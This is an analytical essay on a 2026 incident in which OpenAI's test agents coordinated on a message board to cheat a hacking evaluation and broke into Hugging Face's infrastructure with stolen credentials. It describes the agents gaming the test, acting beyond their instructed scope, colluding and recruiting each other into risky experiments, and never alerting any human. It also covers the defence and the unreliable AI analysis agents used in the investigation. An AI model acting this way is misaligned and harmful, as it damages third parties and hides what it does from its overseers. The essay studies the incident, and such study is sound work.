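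OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own hacking exercise. Some exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They mainly tried to find a general way to pass the test without solving the exercises as instructed. They came to believe that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the test was graded, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

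Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

About 95% of the attackers ran the same internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the internal model for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. The coalition is poor evidence that any group of capable AIs would spontaneously band together, because these agents were near-copies of each other and their training had rewarded something close to what they did.

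The two models may have joined the attack at different rates. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 running the internal model and 122 running GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran the internal model, about 60% of its agents on the board joined, compared with about 30% of Sol's. These numbers are rough, and a short summary under the same title by Greenblatt (2026) describes the 5% as Sol's share of the activity rather than of the agents. Sol's agents may also have run at different times or for shorter periods.

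### Recruitment and sacrifice

The agent that founded the board had a limited budget for its run. About ten hours later, a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget introduced itself, and the founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer became the main coordinator of the cheating research. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer.

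Some experiments were likely to ruin the chances of the agent that ran them but could give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. In one early case, an agent agreed to run a test that might crash it permanently and promised to report back. It never did, and within minutes the others were warning against repeating the test.

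Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent had already spoiled its chance of passing, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but fairness told it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

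Many volunteers believed that they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, though their volunteering looks like altruism and the agents sometimes called it that. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt shortly before finishing, because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its score.

Even so, the agents were more cooperative than the basic models predict. Several shared their knowledge or volunteered for experiments just as their runs were ending, when a selfish agent would stop cooperating. The investigators also didn't notice the free-riding that ruined cooperation in the simulated groups of 64, although agents preferred work that might also help with their own exercises.

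One difference is that the agents did not undergo selection during those few days, so a free rider could not multiply. They also shared a goal, since a general method of cheating would have helped all of them. Kin selection would favour helping copies of oneself, although here the habit more likely came from training.

The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack support the idea that they had a common interest. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it could assign several reasons to the same agent.

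| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was graded | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. Taken at face value, they suggest that most agents joined because they expected to find something useful, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that became one of the attack's leading coordinators hoped to find new ideas in old logs and to "help broader ecosystem".

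### Doubts, refusals and silence

Wijk and colleagues searched a sample of the transcripts and found that agents often described what they or the others were doing as unintended. Many acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was clearly out of scope. One went ahead anyway, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it". These findings contradict Fortune's (2026) claim in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was just completing a task.

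The investigators describe one outright refusal. An agent noticed that another had uploaded malicious datasets, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. They don't report that it tried to dissuade the others, and its refusal had no visible effect on the attack. Fewer than 54 of the 533 agents already on the board stayed out, but the investigators don't say how many of these objected and how many were busy with something else.

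Another agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided that doing so would pose huge ethical risks. As far as the investigators know, it never used the key this way, though it kept using other stolen credentials. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things".

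In one case, an agent's objection changed what another agent did. An agent with access to somebody's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Unsure whether this was appropriate, it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. According to the first agent's notes, the veto came from 38148c. An agent using that name had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and later devised the malicious dataset that opened the way into the company's servers. If this was the same agent, it blocked an attempt to deceive one researcher but helped hundreds of agents break into the platform that researcher used.

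No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, as if it were a legitimate authority. One of them called for urgent containment after seeing a private key in some logs. It is unclear from the report whether anyone responded.

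This silence is striking because a single warning might have been enough. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none would do so was below 0.1%. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or their decisions weren't independent, as one would expect of copies of one model. If the decisions weren't independent, adding more copies does little to raise the chance that one will speak up.

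### A coalition with a narrow goal

The agents cooperated well with each other but were not pro-social, because their shared goal harmed outsiders. They shared discoveries freely, divided up the work, made sacrifices and respected at least one veto, while treating Hugging Face as a source of materials.

But the agents were trying to get a test score, so it would be misleading to see the incident as an uprising. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was, from the attacker's point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal solutions, whereas the transcripts suggest they were mostly trying to learn about the grading, but both goals are narrow.

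This narrowness probably limited the damage. When agents found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they had to attack, the main coordinator of the cheating research seemed to lose interest. An AI that wanted money, lasting access or revenge would have had many uses for the same credentials.

LeCun was right that the sandboxes failed, but wrong that the agents only did what people told them to. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in one target program, and many recognised that they were going beyond that. The environment made the attack possible, and some exercises gave the agents a strong reason to look for a way round them, but neither fact explains why so few stopped when they noticed they were harming a third party.

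One investigator was much more worried than LeCun. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one we will get. This is the investigator's personal opinion, and the investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### AI on the defending side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with much of the defence. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from noise in its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion by linking several signals. The company then had AI agents read the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual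 days and let the company match the attacker's speed.

That claim is fair for the analysis but not for the defence as a whole. The dates come from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the independent investigators, and the times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in an earlier run of the same test, and staff let the run continue |
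| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service the agents had compromised offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 10 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents have administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
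| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single server process to administrative access across several clusters of machines. They were locked out about two days after they first ran their own commands. Against an attacker this fast, responding within two days instead of a week makes little difference to how far the intruder gets, but responding within six hours could limit it substantially. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. This suggests that the delay came partly from waiting for a person to respond.

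Hugging Face may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running simultaneously. By early that morning, the eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were no longer active. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, but don't know which. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. The lockout still mattered, because the remaining agents were using stolen access until 13 July, but it doesn't show that AI-assisted defenders could have expelled the coalition at full strength.

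OpenAI's defences did worse. The June alert led staff to the test and to the agents' use of an improvised message board, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand why the communication between agents mattered. The company didn't connect its agents to the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. A better detector would not have helped in June, because people received the warning and misjudged it.

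OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It had switched many of them off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. The independent investigators thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

### When safeguards hinder the defender

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

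Hugging Face called this an asymmetry, since no usage policy bound the attacker while filters blocked the defender's own tools. It didn't yet know whose model had attacked it, or that the asymmetry was greater because OpenAI had deliberately turned safeguards off for the attackers. The incident shows how restraint can put a defender at a disadvantage, although here the filters imposed that restraint on a defender that had no wish to harm anyone.

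The company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but it didn't conclude that providers should drop their filters. Providers could also approve defenders in advance and give them fuller access, which would help organisations that can't run a large model themselves. But an attacker that took over an approved account would gain the same access, and small organisations that never apply would remain unprotected.

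Strong models can also help find weaknesses before an attacker does. Since the incident, OpenAI has used its models to search for vulnerabilities in its critical infrastructure. Its agents had also exploited flaws in a widely used software service. OpenAI reported those flaws to the developer and helped test the repairs, which should benefit all the service's other customers. The report doesn't give the share of existing flaws that these efforts found.

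Much of the necessary defence works the same way whether the intruder is a person or a swarm of AI agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker used known techniques, though its speed and autonomy were new. It recommends familiar measures: isolating whatever runs code, giving each program as few permissions as possible, using credentials that soon expire, and watching for machine accounts that behave strangely.

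Hugging Face's success doesn't settle whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. The company assessed its own performance and didn't disclose how many attacks its system misses or how many false alarms it raises. In a fair comparison, independent testers would have the same models attack and defend the same systems, and would measure how often the attackers got in, how quickly the defenders noticed and how many flaws the defenders repaired first. The balance between offence and defence depends on all three, and a single intrusion is little evidence about any of them.

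### Investigators that share a model with the suspects

In the independent investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to examine the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than three people could read in six days. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

The analysis agents made the investigation possible but were unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

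The investigators found no specific lie by their analysis agents, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one. Reading hundreds of transcripts about collusion might even have made the agents more inclined to collude. The debate about Wentworth's essay raised the same problem of shared blind spots. A second model from another company might have caught some errors, and people could have compared the two models' findings without trusting either.

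### Has an AI agent ever stopped another?

To keep bad AI systems in check without constant human help, some good ones must be able to stop them on their own initiative. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the independent investigation documents an AI agent acting without human direction to stop an attack by other agents.

The vetoed email comes closest to a pro-social AI defeating an antisocial one, since one agent stopped another from deceiving someone without human involvement. But the veto prevented only one step of an attack that the agents' group went on to pursue. The warnings against repeating the fatal experiment also changed other agents' behaviour, but they protected the coalition, not its victims. At Hugging Face, AI noticed the intruder, but the disclosure doesn't credit AI with any of the measures that removed it. Nothing indicates that another AI agent caused so many runs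 to end suddenly on 12 July.

The coalition would have been vulnerable to an insider that wanted to stop it. For most of the attack, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody had wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys, but at least one acted on a signed order without checking the signature. A pro-social agent could have issued false orders to slow the attack, or argued against it on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe no agent that tried either.

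AI agents may still be able to police each other. OpenAI hadn't asked any of these agents to protect outsiders or given them an obvious way to reach a human. In a controlled test, a developer could give a few agents on a similar board a reporting channel and an instruction to protect third parties, then count how often they report an attack, talk others out of it or join in. If some of these agents were copies of the attacking model and the rest ran on a different model, the test would also show whether agents are more reluctant to act against copies of themselves.
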